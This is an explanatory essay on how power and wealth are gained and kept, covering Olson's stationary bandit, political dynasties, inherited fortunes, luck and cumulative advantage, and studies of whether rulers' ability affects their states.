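Olson argues that a roving bandit takes everything, because whatever he leaves will go to the next gang. The villagers then have no reason to produce more than they can hide. A gang strong enough to hold the area against the others gains by taking only part of each harvest, so that people keep farming. Suppose a valley produces 1,000 sacks of grain untaxed, and 10 fewer for every percentage point of tax. At a tax of 90%, it produces only 100 sacks and the bandit gets 90. At 50%, it produces 500 and he gets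 250, which is the most he can take.

The settled bandit also has a reason to provide public goods. At a tax of 50%, he gains from digging a canal as long as each sack he puts into it adds more than two sacks to the harvest. He is still a thief, but he now gains from protecting and improving the valley, and in time he may claim to be a king collecting taxes.

Olson's account is theoretical, and its closest modern test comes from eastern Congo. In *On the Origins of the State* (2020), Raúl Sánchez de la Sierra studied how armed groups there responded when the price of coltan, an ore used in electronics, jumped in 2000. Coltan is bulky and hard to hide, so it is easy to tax. The groups took lasting control of coltan mines, where they taxed output and provided protection. They did not do the same at gold mines when the price of gold later rose, since miners can easily hide gold. This supports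 Olson's claim that armed men settle down when it is profitable, though it doesn't show how one commander came to lead his group instead of another.

Olson's argument also holds only if the bandit expects to stay. A ruler who thinks his generals will remove him next month gains nothing from a canal that will take three years to dig, so he may strip the country as a roving bandit would.

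## Inherited wealth and office

Olson thought subjects could gain from hereditary rule because a settled bandit has more reason to dig a canal if he expects his son to rule after him. Hereditary rule also gives power to people who never had to win it. Most modern governments are not hereditary, but the children of politicians and rich people still reach office and wealth far more often than other children.

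A *dynasty* is a family in which several members hold power or great wealth in succession. Parents can pass on money, a well-known name, contacts, an upbringing that teaches useful habits, and genes. Most children get all of these from the same two people, so a correlation between parents' and children's wealth or power can't show which inheritance matters. Researchers therefore look for cases where parents pass on only some of these things. Adopted children, for example, get their adoptive parents' money and upbringing but not their genes.

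### Relatives in Congress

In *Political Dynasties* (2009), Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Snyder traced the family ties of everyone who served in the US Congress between 1789 and 1996. About 8.7% of members had a relative who had served before them. The Breckinridge family supplied 17 members. The share of members from such families fell from 11% before 1859 to 7% after 1966, but dynasties are still far more common in Congress than in other occupations.

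A talented family might produce many politicians even if holding office did nothing for the next generation. Dal Bó and colleagues separate the two possibilities with a simple model. Let *y* be a person's political power and *k* their "political capital", which covers anything that helps them gain power, from talent to a famous name. Then

*y* = α + β*k* + chance

and the successor's political capital is

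*k*′ = δ*k* + γ*y*.

Politicians' children may inherit advantages the family would have passed on anyway, such as genes, and further advantages from the parent's time in office. If time in office does add to what they inherit, power perpetuates itself. Comparing long-serving politicians with short-serving ones can't isolate this effect, because those who serve longer probably had more political capital to begin with.

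Close elections help separate the effect of holding office from the advantages a family already had, because members of Congress who barely won their first re-election had about as much political capital as those who barely lost. The winners served longer, and their relatives were more likely to enter Congress later. Dal Bó and colleagues got a similar result when they used the re-election rate of a member's party colleagues in the same state and year to predict whether the member would be re-elected. They estimate that serving more than one term doubles the chance that a relative will later enter Congress.

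About 65% of members of Congress served more than one term, and 8.6% of all members had a relative who entered after them. If serving more than one term doubled everyone's chance of having such a relative, the chance would be about 5% for one-term members and 10% for the others. Most political careers therefore don't start a dynasty, though even 5% is far higher than an ordinary family's chance. The effect may depend on the political system, since narrow wins in elections to the British House of Commons don't seem to help relatives in the same way.

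Dal Bó and colleagues don't settle whether political families owe their advantage to their name, their contacts or something else, but they offer some clues. Members from these families were less likely to have held public office before, so they don't seem to have inherited a devotion to public service. They were more likely to represent the state where they were born, where a family's name and friends are most useful. They were also less common where the parties competed closely and a party could lose the seat by nominating someone for their family connections.

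### Japan and other democracies

In most democracies, the proportion of legislators from political families falls over time and rarely exceeds 10%, according to Smith's *Dynasties and Democracy* (2018). Japan is the major exception. In recent years, over a quarter of its legislators have come from such families. Members of these families have also held about two-thirds of recent cabinet posts, so family seems to matter even more for promotion than for election. In a review of the book, Machidori (2021) adds that children of members of Japan's parliament were prime minister for 18 of the first 20 years of this century.

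Smith says political heirs have an "inherited incumbency advantage" because they start with much of the help that a sitting member normally enjoys. He attributes Japan's dynasties largely to its electoral rules. Until a reform in 1994, several candidates from the same party often competed in one district, so voters couldn't choose between them by party. Each candidate built a personal organisation of supporters, who wanted another candidate when he retired and often chose his son. The reform limited each party to one candidate per district, and dynasties have since begun to decline.

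Farida Jalalzai and Meg Rincker (2018), in *Blood Is Thicker than Water*, examined 1,029 presidents and prime ministers who held office between 2000 and 2017 and found that 119 of them, or 12%, came from political families. Only a tiny fraction of any population belongs to such a family, so the advantage must be very large, though most leaders rose without it.

### Wealth and adopted children

Fagereng, Mogstad and Rønning (2021), in *Why Do Wealthy Parents Have Wealthy Children?*, studied children born in South Korea whom Norwegian couples adopted as infants. The adoption agency assigned children to approved couples effectively at random, so children in rich homes were no more gifted on average than those in poorer ones. For each extra $10,000 of wealth the adoptive parents had, the child had about $2,250 more as an adult. The children were unrelated to their adoptive parents, so genes can't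 explain this gap.

In *Poor Little Rich Kids?* (2020), Sandra Black and three co-authors used Swedish records that identify adopted children's biological and adoptive parents. Adoptees' wealth depended much more on the wealth of the parents who raised them than on that of their biological parents, even before they had inherited anything, and the difference grew once they had. Upbringing mattered relatively less for education than for saving and investing.

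These results need not conflict with the evidence on earnings and test scores, because a child can inherit much of its ability from its parents and still owe most of its fortune to their money. Neither study provides much evidence about the very rich. Adoptive parents had to meet an agency's standards, and few of them owned enough to give a child economic power over other people.

### Florence and China

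Family advantages can last for centuries. Guglielmo Barone and Sauro Mocetti compared Florence's tax records of 1427 with those of 2011, using surnames to link modern taxpayers to their probable ancestors. In a 2016 summary, they reported that people whose surname was at the 90th percentile of earnings in 1427 earned about 5% more in 2011 than people whose surname was at the 10th. The gap in property and other real wealth was more than 10%.

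A 5% gap is too small to predict much about any particular Florentine, and it is surprising only because so many generations have passed. Barone and Mocetti estimate that a 10% difference in the ancestors' earnings goes with a difference of about 0.4% today. If each generation kept half of its parents' advantage, almost nothing would be left after twenty generations. If each kept 85%, about 4% would be left, as in Florence. However, the comparison includes only surnames that survived in the city, and families that kept their money may have been less likely to leave or die out.

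After the Communist revolution, China's new government confiscated landlords' land, and during the Cultural Revolution it closed schools and discriminated against people from formerly privileged families. *Persistence through Revolutions* (Alesina et al., 2020) reports that these measures made the next generation much more equal. Yet the grandchildren of the old elite now earn 16% more than other people their age, have more schooling, and are more likely to believe that hard work brings success.

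Since the state had taken the land, money can't explain much of this recovery. Alesina and colleagues attribute it to skills and values that parents taught at home and to networks of relatives that survived the revolution. Their evidence doesn't rule out a role for genes, but it suggests that confiscating fortunes reduces a family's advantage for a generation without ending it.

### Gregory Clark's genetic explanation

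The economic historian Gregory Clark thinks genes explain most of this persistence. In *The Son Also Rises* (2014) he followed rare surnames in several countries and concluded that families keep 70% to 80% of their social status from one generation to the next, far more than ordinary comparisons of parents and children imply. He argues that the estimates differ because income or occupation in any one generation is a noisy measure of a family's underlying status, and averaging over many people with the same surname removes the noise.

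*The Inheritance of Social Status* (Clark, 2023) argues that social status is inherited genetically, using a family tree of 422,374 English people born over four centuries. The resemblance in status between relatives falls by about 21% with each generation that separates them, and even fourth cousins are slightly alike. This rate hardly changed between 1600 and 2022, although England introduced free schools and a welfare state during that time.

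Clark compares the observed rate with a standard genetic model. If many genes with small effects determine a trait and couples pair up at random, a child keeps on average half of a parent's distance from the mean. If partners resemble each other, the child gets similar genes from both sides and keeps more. With a correlation of *m* between partners, the share is (1 + *m*)/2. Clark's data imply that *m* is 0.57, which gives 0.785, almost exactly the observed rate.

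The fit is impressive, but it doesn't show that genes are the cause. Rich people tend to marry each other and pass on money, schooling and contacts to children who do the same, which can also produce a steady decline with distance. Benning and colleagues reanalysed Clark's work in *Confounding Fuels Misinterpretation in Human Genetics* and argue that it confuses genetic inheritance with other kinds of inheritance within families. Critics of the surname method add that people with the same rare name often share an ethnic group or a region, so the method may measure how slowly groups converge and overstate persistence within individual families.

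The adoption studies are the best evidence against Clark on wealth because, unlike his family trees, they can separate genes from upbringing. His case is stronger for education, where biological parents matter more. Genes, money and upbringing may also have each contributed in different centuries, which would make a single rate of persistence partly a coincidence.

### Heirs as managers

An heir who takes over a company does not have to compete for the job against everyone who could do it. Heads of Swedish family firms had somewhat lower test scores than other chief executives, but that doesn't show that they run their firms worse. Simply comparing profits can't show it either, because families may keep control when business is good and bring in outsiders when it is bad.

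*Inside the Family Firm* (Bennedsen, Nielsen and colleagues, 2007) describes a natural experiment in Denmark. When a departing chief executive's first child was a boy, a relative took over the firm about 39% of the time, compared with about 29% when the first child was a girl. A baby's sex is a matter of chance and shouldn't otherwise affect profits decades later, so any difference in performance between the two groups of firms probably comes from the extra family successions.

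Family succession reduced firms' operating return on assets by an estimated four percentage points or more. The damage was greatest in large firms, in fast-growing industries and where the workforce was highly skilled. The estimate compares firms with first-born sons to other firms. Only one in ten of the firms with first-born sons chose a relative because of the child's sex, so if profitability fell by half a percentage point more across all of them, each succession decided by the child's sex would have lowered it by about five points.

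The estimate applies to families that would have promoted a son but not a daughter, and these families may have paid less attention to ability than other families. Most of the firms were also small and privately owned. Still, the owners' relatives got the jobs despite doing them worse on average, which is hard to explain unless ownership itself gave the families power.

### How many billionaires inherited

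The Swiss bank UBS (2026) counted 3,302 billionaires in its latest annual report, of whom 2,301 were self-made and 1,001 were "multi-generational". About 30% owe their place to inheritance, up from 29% a year earlier. Self-made billionaires hold more than two-thirds of the group's wealth. In the United States, UBS classed 74% of billionaires as self-made in 2025.

The number of billionaire heirs grew by 16% in the latest year, compared with 12% for self-made billionaires. The table shows how people first became billionaires in the three previous years, using figures from the 2023 and 2025 editions of UBS's *Billionaire Ambitions Report*.

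| Year of report | New heirs | Their average fortune | New self-made billionaires | Their average fortune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 53 | $2.8 billion | 84 | $1.7 billion |
| 2024 | 107 | $2.0 billion | 161 | $1.9 billion |
| 2025 | 91 | $3.3 billion | 196 | $2.0 billion |

More people will inherit large fortunes as today's founders die. In 2025, the 890 billionaires aged 70 or over who had children owned $5.9 trillion. UBS expects this money to pass to their children by 2040, a projection that leaves out taxes, charitable gifts and growth. Fortune (2026) reports an estimate by Altrata, a wealth-data firm, that $6.6 trillion will go to about 5,000 spouses and children within ten years. That averages $1.3 billion each, so many will inherit less than a billion, and Altrata expects that most billionaires will still be self-made.

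These shares depend on what "self-made" means. UBS's 2025 report doesn't define the term when describing its methods. The business magazine Forbes scores the 400 richest Americans from 1 to 10, where 1 to 5 means they inherited some or all of their fortune and 6 to 10 means they built it themselves (Dolidze 2021, *The Forbes 400 Self-Made Score*). Someone with rich parents who founds a company can score 7 and count as self-made, while someone who turned a small inherited firm into a billion-dollar one scores 5 and doesn't count.

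The magazine still uses the score, which Deseret News (2026) says measures the "distance traveled", and for one recent list it accepted only people who scored 9 or 10. Counting only those scores would classify far fewer billionaires as self-made, because rich and middle-class parents also help their children in ways that don't appear in a will. Levine and Rubinstein found that people from richer families are more likely to own an incorporated business even when their test scores are the same.

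Heirs have an enormous advantage even under the strictest definition of inheritance. About one person in 2.5 million is a billionaire. If only one in ten children of billionaires became a billionaire, those children would still be 250,000 times as likely as the average person to become one.

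## Luck and cumulative advantage

Being born to a billionaire is good luck, but luck also affects people later in life. It can decide a single contest, as in 2000, when George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. A small early success, lucky or not, can also make later successes more likely, so two equally able people can end up with very unequal wealth or power. Sociologists call this process *cumulative advantage*, or the *Matthew effect*.

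Researchers have to test for luck directly, because the differences in power that intelligence doesn't explain also reflect ambition, allies, family and measurement error.

### The Matthew effect

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) that famous scientists get more credit than unknown ones for the same work. When a professor and a student write a paper together, readers remember the professor. Fame then attracts money and good students, which help the professor make the next discovery. Merton named the effect after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, "for whosoever hath, to him shall be given". He relied heavily on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, and later wrote that the article should have appeared under both their names.

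Talented people would succeed repeatedly even without cumulative advantage, so repeated success doesn't prove that Merton was right. To separate the effects of talent and cumulative advantage, researchers need to run the same competition several times or give some people a success they didn't earn.

### Eight versions of the same music market

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran a competition between songs several times in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. On their website, 14,341 people, most of them American teenagers and young adults, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. A fifth of the visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs, and the researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity in this group.

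The researchers assigned everyone else at random to one of eight "worlds", where visitors could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads. They ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people in each world each time.

Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among the people who chose independently. A song's share of downloads also differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over the screen. Watts later wrote in the *New York Times* that the song "Lockdown" by 52metro ranked 26th among the independent listeners, first in one world and 40th in another.

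### Giving people a success they didn't earn

In *Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics* (van de Rijt, Kang and colleagues, 2014), researchers gave a success to randomly chosen users of four real websites.

| Website | Random gift | Measure of later success | Without the gift | With the gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter, for raising money | A donation | At least one more donation | 39% | 70% |
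| Epinions, for product reviews | A "very helpful" rating | A "very helpful" score two weeks later | 77% | 90% |
| Wikipedia | An award for a productive editor | At least one more award within five months | 31% | 40% |
| Change.org, for petitions | 12 signatures | At least one more signature | 52% | 66% |

Bigger gifts helped little more than small ones. In a second Kickstarter experiment, 32% of projects without a gift attracted a donation, compared with 74% of those with one early donor and 87% of those with four. The difference between one donor and four was not statistically significant. Van de Rijt and colleagues therefore doubt that cumulative advantage alone can produce extreme inequality. In a university press release, *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014), Kang, one of the researchers, said that help has much more effect on people who start with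 very little.

In *Success breeds success up to a point*, the sociologist Kieran Healy (2014) considered it important that these effects appeared on sites designed to reward quality. He also concluded that the obvious strategy is to fake an early success. Fake failures may have less effect. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment in which researchers randomly gave comments on a website positive or negative ratings. The positive ratings attracted more positive ones, while other users offset the negative ones.

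The petitions are the closest of the four cases to politics, and they showed the weakest result. The average petition gained 2.32 signatures with the gift and 1.74 without it, a gap that could be chance. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016) tried again in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, with 400 petitions of their own asking American states to raise taxes on the rich. They gave each petition 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures. Not counting people who signed several of the petitions, the petitions given 5 signatures gained 0.47 more on average, and those given 59 gained 0.81. It took about 150 early signatures to attract one more. The effect would probably be larger if the early signatures came from friends, or if there were enough of them to put a petition on the site's list of popular ones, which there weren't in this experiment.

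### Scientists on either side of a threshold

Evidence from Kickstarter donations may not apply to careers. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied young Dutch scientists who applied for a €250,000 grant soon after their doctorates. The funding agency ranked the applicants and funded everyone above a cut-off. Scientists just above and just below it had nearly identical scores, so which of them won was close to chance.

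| | Just below the cut-off | Just above the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor by 2018 | 19% | 28% |

In the eight years after a grant competition, researchers who had narrowly won received more than twice as much money from later grants as those who had narrowly lost, a difference of about €180,000. The winners had not published more or been cited more often, so better research doesn't seem to explain the gap.

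Some of the losers had stopped applying. If the first grant had changed only the number who applied, about 15% of the winners would have won a mid-career grant, since 59% of them applied and one in four of the losers who applied succeeded. The other 11 points of the winners' success rate must come from something else, such as reviewers being impressed by the first grant, or the grant giving winners time to write better proposals.

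A much larger replication found a smaller effect. Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) examined 14 funding programmes in Europe and North America. Among applicants near the threshold, 20% of those who had won an early grant later won another, compared with 18% of those who had not. Most of these programmes had no strict cut-off, which makes the comparison less reliable. Earlier winners applied more often, but reviewers did not score them higher. The gap may therefore come more from people giving up after an early failure than from prejudice in favour of past winners. The same might happen in politics, where many defeated candidates never stand again.

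### A little luck in a large contest

In *Success and Luck* (2016), the economist Robert Frank used a simulation to show that luck can decide a contest even when it makes up only 2% of performance. In each contest, 100,000 contestants received separate random scores from 0 to 100 for ability, effort and luck, with ability and effort each making up 49% of performance. The winners had an average luck score of about 90, and in about 78% of the contests somebody else had more skill (ability and effort combined).

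Luck can decide the winner because the leaders are so close in skill. In a contest this large, about 20 people typically average more than 99 out of 100 for ability and effort. Less than a point of skill separates them, while luck can change their performance by up to two points. The most skilled person usually has average luck, and at least one of the others is probably very lucky.

The winners are still extremely good, with an average skill of about 99.6, compared with 99.8 for the most skilled contestant. Contest size also matters. With only 100 contestants, the most skilled one wins about nine times in ten.

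Frank's result depends on how he distributed the scores. He made every score from 0 to 100 equally likely, which puts many contestants close to the maximum. On a bell curve, the top scores are further apart. If ability, effort and luck all follow bell curves and the weights stay the same, the most skilled contestant wins more than nine times in ten. But with a 2% weight, luck then accounts for less than 0.1% of the variance in performance, which is implausibly little for an election or a new company. If luck accounted for 10% of the variance, the most skilled of 100,000 people would win only about 40% of the time.

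### Why the most successful may not be the most able

In Frank's contests, the winner is nearly as skilled as the best contestant. Denrell and Liu (2012) argue in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* that the very top performers can be less able, on average, than those just below them. This can happen when success depends more on past success in some settings than in others.

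Suppose half of all people are able and have a 70% chance of success in their first year of work, while the others have a 30% chance. Half of each group work in steady trades, where the chances are the same every year, whatever happened before. The rest work in trades where the first year's result repeats every year, because the early winners keep all the customers. After ten years, everyone with exactly eight successes comes from a steady trade, and 99% of them are able. Almost everyone with ten successes comes from the other trades, and only 71% of them are able. A perfect record is therefore evidence of ability, but weaker evidence than eight successes out of ten.

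Related results suggest that this problem isn't confined to one model. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, in *When More Selection is Worse*, show that repeated elimination can first raise the average skill of the survivors and then lower it. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, show that predicting a huge hit can be a sign of poor judgement. Someone who always makes wild forecasts will predict the rare extreme event that careful forecasters miss, but will be wrong about most other things. An investor who became rich from one improbable bet may be that kind of forecaster.

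Among real top earners, the Swedish plateau in test scores would fit Denrell and Liu's argument, but average scores in Finland and Norway kept rising into the top 1%. Average scores could still fall among the few hundred richest people, whom those studies can't examine separately.

### Large fortunes from equal starts

Enormous fortunes can also arise without differences in skill, and without one success making the next more likely. Suppose a million people each start with $100,000. Every year, each of them tosses a coin and either gains 30% or loses 20%. Because 30% of a large fortune is more money than 30% of a small one, the gaps keep widening.

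After 40 years, the median person has had 20 good years and owns about $219,000. The chance that somebody has had at least 35 good years is about even, and that person would own at least $319 million, more than 1,400 times the median. The richest 1% own about a fifth of all the money, and would own over two-fifths if the game lasted 80 years. Economists call this proportional random growth, and the French engineer Robert Gibrat used it in 1931 to explain why a few firms become so large.

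Skill can still matter a great deal in this game. Suppose one person in ten has a 55% chance of a good year instead of 50%. Each of these skilled players is about 17 times as likely as an ordinary player to have 35 good years, so they would make up about two-thirds of the players who do. Most of the skilled players would still never become very rich.

Real fortunes are at least as concentrated. Daniel and Todd report in *How much does performance differ between people?* that the top 0.5% of companies funded by Y Combinator, an American investor in startups, account for more than two-thirds of their total market value. But this figure doesn't show whether luck or talent produced the concentration. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues point out that such extreme distributions fit models in which success makes further success more likely, but also appear when small differences in an unobserved trait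 lead to large differences in success.

### The talent-versus-luck model

A better-known simulation adds talent to random growth. In *Talent versus Luck* (2018), Alessandro Pluchino, Alessio Biondo and Andrea Rapisarda gave 1,000 simulated people a talent between 0 and 1, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0.6 and SD 0.1. Everyone began with 10 units of capital and stayed in one place for a 40-year career, while lucky and unlucky events moved around at random. An unlucky event halved the capital of anyone it hit, and a lucky event doubled it with a probability equal to the person's talent.

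A small minority ended up with most of the capital. In the run described in most detail, the richest person had a talent of 0.61, barely above average, and finished with 2,560 units of capital. The most talented person, at 0.89, finished with less than one unit.

The usual objection is that the model's assumptions produce this result. Talented people in the model can't find more opportunities, avoid disasters or move somewhere better. They are only more likely to benefit from a lucky event, and the narrow spread of talent keeps that advantage small. Someone 1 SD above average has a 0.7 chance of using each lucky event, compared with 0.6 for an average person, so over five lucky events they can expect half a doubling of capital more. One additional lucky event gives the average person an expected 0.6 of a doubling. If talented people could avoid some unlucky events, talent would matter much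 more.

The objection is right that the model doesn't measure how much luck matters in any real economy. Its richest man is also much closer to average in talent than the typical head of a large Swedish company. But the model does refute the common inference that a person with a thousand times the average fortune must have far more talent than average.

### Where luck stops

Quality limited luck in the music experiment. The songs that independent listeners liked best almost never did badly in any world, and those they liked least almost never did very well. The songs in between could end up almost anywhere. Salganik and colleagues think social influence is far stronger in real markets, where advertising and reviews add to it, so quality may limit luck less there. If politics works in a similar way, luck affects which of many competent candidates wins much more than it affects whether a hopeless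 one does.

Polls show voters and donors who is ahead, much as the download counts did, and officers deciding whether to join a coup also guess what others will do. But luck is harder to measure in politics because nobody can rerun an election or a coup eight times to see how often the same person wins.

Close elections come nearest to assigning political office by chance. David Lee (2008) found that parties that had barely won a seat in the US House of Representatives were far more likely to win it at the next election than parties that had barely lost. This looks like cumulative advantage that begins with a few hundred votes. However, Devin Caughey and Jasjeet Sekhon (2011) found that the narrow winners of House seats already had more money and were more often incumbents than the narrow losers, so chance alone did not decide these elections. Andrew Eggers and colleagues (2015) checked more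 than 40,000 close races, including many in other countries, and found no similar pattern elsewhere.

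## Whether a ruler's ability changes what happens to the state

Luck may decide who wins a close election, but that matters to everyone else only if the winner governs differently from the loser. Rulers who owe their position to family, allies or chance can still govern better if they are able. Thomas Carlyle wrote in 1841 that the history of the world is the biography of great men, while Tolstoy called leaders "history's slaves". Friedrich Engels thought that if Napoleon had never lived, someone else would have filled his place.

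Comparing successful states with failing ones can't show whether a ruler's ability matters, because a state's fortunes also affect who rules it. American presidents are more likely to win re-election in a boom, and coups are rarer in fast-growing countries. Researchers therefore look for rulers who gained or lost power for reasons unrelated to how their country was doing.

### Leaders who died in office

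A heart attack or a plane crash can kill a leader in good times or bad. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) studied 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000. They compared the growth of average income in the five years before each death with growth in the five years after.

Economic growth changed sharply after some leaders died. China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% a year after his death. Mozambique's shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised all private land, and grew by 2.4% a year after he died. Average growth hardly changed across all 57 leaders' deaths that Jones and Olken studied, but this would be expected even if leaders matter a great deal, since growth should fall after a good leader dies and rise after a bad one does. Jones and Olken therefore tested whether the changes in either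 direction were larger than usual for those countries.

They were. The variance of the changes was 31% higher than ordinary fluctuations would produce. Growth in these countries had an SD of about 6 percentage points from year to year, and each average covered five years. If θ is the extra annual growth under a leader who is 1 SD better than average, then

θ² = 0.31 × 6² ÷ 5,

which makes θ about 1.5 percentage points. At 2% growth a country doubles its income in 35 years, and at 3.5% it takes only 20. The formula assumes that successors resemble their predecessors no more than any other leader would. If they do resemble them, the true effect is larger. The same test found nothing unusual at false dates five or six years before the real deaths.

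Among autocrats the effect was 2.1 points, and it was strongest where there were no political parties or legislature. Jones and Olken found no detectable effect in democracies. A democratic leader's ability may still matter, because the test detects only differences between successive leaders, and parties that compete for the same voters may choose similar people.

China's economy grew faster after Mao because his successors chose different policies, which they could have done without being cleverer than he was.

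Jones and Olken left assassinations out of this study because trouble in a country may provoke them. In *Hit or Miss?* (2009), they compared successful and failed attempts on the lives of world leaders from 1875 to 2004, since whether an attempt succeeded was largely luck. Countries whose autocrat died were 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy in the following year than countries whose autocrat survived, and the moves tended to last. A leader's survival can therefore change a country's institutions, but this doesn't show whether his ability matters.

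### Educated leaders

Besley, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol (2011), in *Do Educated Leaders Matter?*, came closer to measuring ability. They extended the method to more than 1,000 leaders between 1875 and 2004 and separated those with a postgraduate degree from the rest. Their main result, as quoted in a 2011 Roving Bandit blog post of the same title, was that annual growth fell by 0.71 percentage points after an educated leader's departure and by 0.05 points after the death of a less educated one.

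A degree also reflects diligence and family money, so it is a rough measure of ability. The timing of these leaders' deaths was random, but countries that choose lawyers and economists as leaders may still differ from others in ways that also affect growth. If education itself helped, growth should have risen slightly after less educated leaders died, because some of their successors would have had more schooling. It didn't, although this could be because most successors were no better educated.

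In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) estimated how much each leader contributed to economic growth. They found that few leaders had a statistically significant effect and concluded that it is difficult to know which leaders are good for growth.

This doesn't contradict Jones and Olken, who estimated how much leaders differ in general. Growth varies by 6 points from year to year, so the average over a ten-year reign has a standard error of 6 ÷ √10, or 1.9 points. That is more than the 1.5-point difference between a good leader and an average one. By the usual standard of two standard errors, a good leader would have to rule for about 64 years before his record could be distinguished from chance. Citizens who judge a ruler by a few years of growth are therefore mostly judging luck.

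### Monarchs who inherited inbreeding

The ideal experiment would hand countries to rulers of varying ability at random. European monarchies came fairly close to this, according to Ottinger and Voigtländer, in *History's Masters*. They studied 339 reigns in 13 states between the tenth and eighteenth centuries. (An earlier version had 331 monarchs, the number given in NBER's *Do Leaders Matter?*, a summary by an American economic research organisation.)

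The first part of the argument is that succession was hereditary. In most of these states the throne went to the late king's eldest living son or, if he had none, to a close relative. A state in trouble could not choose a more able successor, as a party or a company might.

Second, royal families had been marrying their relatives for centuries. The coefficient of inbreeding is the probability that a person's two copies of a gene come from the same ancestor. It is 6.25% for a child of first cousins, 12.5% for a child of an uncle and niece, and 25% for a child of siblings. A higher coefficient means a greater risk of inheriting two copies of a harmful gene. A large genetic study that Ottinger and Voigtländer cite found that inbreeding at the level of first cousins lowers cognitive ability by about 0.3 SD.

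Carlos II of Spain had an inbreeding coefficient of 25.4%. His parents were uncle and niece, and their ancestors had also repeatedly married relatives. He began to talk at four and to walk at eight, and Spain declined under his rule. Carlos III, who became king of Spain in 1759, had a coefficient of only 3.9%, and one historian judged him probably the most successful European ruler of his generation.

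Royal families didn't know that inbreeding was harmful, and some saw it as a sign of a pure bloodline. Inbreeding therefore gave some states less able monarchs than others, roughly at random. Using a historian's grades of monarchs' ability, Ottinger and Voigtländer found that heirs who were 1 SD more inbred were about 0.3 SD less able on average. The table shows what happened to their states.

| Outcome during the reign | Effect of 1 SD more inbreeding | Implied effect of 1 SD more ability |
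|---|---|---|
| Overall performance of the state, as the same historian graded it | −0.25 SD | +0.8 SD |
| Territory | −5% | +16% |
| Urban population | −4% | +14% |

The last column is the effect of inbreeding on the state divided by its effect on the ruler's ability. In the first row, 0.25 ÷ 0.31 is about 0.8. This method is valid only if inbreeding affected states solely through the ruler's ability.

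That assumption would fail if struggling states had been more likely to marry their princes to cousins, because the next king would then have been more inbred and would also have inherited a struggling state. Ottinger and Voigtländer therefore repeated the analysis using only the inbreeding from marriages before that of the king's parents. The results were similar, though less precise. More inbred rulers were no shorter or weaker than others, and they didn't have noticeably fewer children or shorter lives.

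Abler monarchs improved their states' finances, administration, and law and order. They fought fewer foreign wars but won a larger share of their battles. Their states' urban populations grew mainly because they gained cities from other states, and the cities they already had grew no faster than under other rulers.

The harm came mostly from the most inbred 30% of rulers. The effect of ability remained when Ottinger and Voigtländer left out Carlos II and the few others as inbred as a child of an uncle and niece. But the study is mainly about the damage a ruler of low ability can do, and it provides little evidence that a brilliant king governed better than a clever one. That comparison is more relevant to modern leaders, few of whom have below-average ability.

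### How Woods graded the monarchs

The grades came from Frederick Adams Woods, who lectured in biology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the early twentieth century. He read biographical dictionaries and histories and gave each monarch a plus, a minus or a plus-minus for intellect. In a 1913 book, he graded the state's condition during each reign in the same way. The danger is that historians call a king able because his country did well. Woods also believed in eugenics and wanted to show that talent ran in royal families.

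His beliefs should have worked against the main finding, because he expected marriages within successful dynasties to produce better rulers. His treatment of gaps between monarchs is harder to defend. When nobody held the throne, as in England under Oliver Cromwell, he gave the ruler a minus, reasoning that a monarch who let this happen must have been weak. But leaving out these periods makes the link between ability and performance slightly stronger.

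Ottinger and Voigtländer checked Woods's grades in their *Supplement to History's Masters*. A research assistant graded the same rulers from online encyclopedias, without looking at Woods's verdicts, and felt able to judge 171 of them. The assistant and Woods agreed on 98 and gave opposite grades to 20, and their grades had a correlation of about 0.5. In a simple comparison within each state, 1 SD more ability went with 0.62 SD better performance using Woods's grades and 0.46 SD using the new ones.

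This check makes it unlikely that Woods invented the pattern, but it can't rule out hindsight, because the encyclopedias rely on historians who also knew how each reign had ended. Land area and the coefficient of inbreeding don't depend on anyone's opinion of the king, so the finding that more inbred rulers lost territory relative to others is much more secure than the explanation that they lost it because they lacked intelligence.

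In an analysis they call exploratory, Ottinger and Voigtländer estimate that cognitive ability accounts for about three-quarters of the effect of inbreeding, and that non-cognitive traits such as emotional stability account for much less. But they judged temperament from the adjectives Woods used and scored it as average if he mentioned nothing, so the analysis had little chance of detecting an effect of temperament. The figures would look much the same if inbreeding had made kings rash, rash kings had lost wars, and historians had then called them stupid. The study shows that a king's personal qualities mattered, and that intelligence was probably one of them.

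### Where parliaments limited the monarch

A monarch's ability seems to have mattered only where he was free to use it. Before 1600, the English state performed better under more capable monarchs, and the link was about as strong as in France or Spain. It disappeared in the century of the Civil War and the Glorious Revolution. According to NBER's summary, the link was strongest in Prussia, where few institutions restrained the king.

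Ottinger and Voigtländer tested this across all the states by scoring the limits on each ruler's power from 1 to 7. They scored the limits in place five to ten years before the reign, so that the ruler's own conduct could not affect the score. Under rulers who faced few limits, an increase of one standard deviation in ability was associated with 14% more territory and 16% more urban population. Under rulers who faced substantial limits, the effect was slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero.

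Only about 5% of the reigns, or roughly 15, counted as constrained, so this result depends on a few countries. A cruder measure, how often parliament met, gave the same pattern. The finding is also more believable because Jones and Olken found the same contrast between autocracies and democracies using modern data and a different method.

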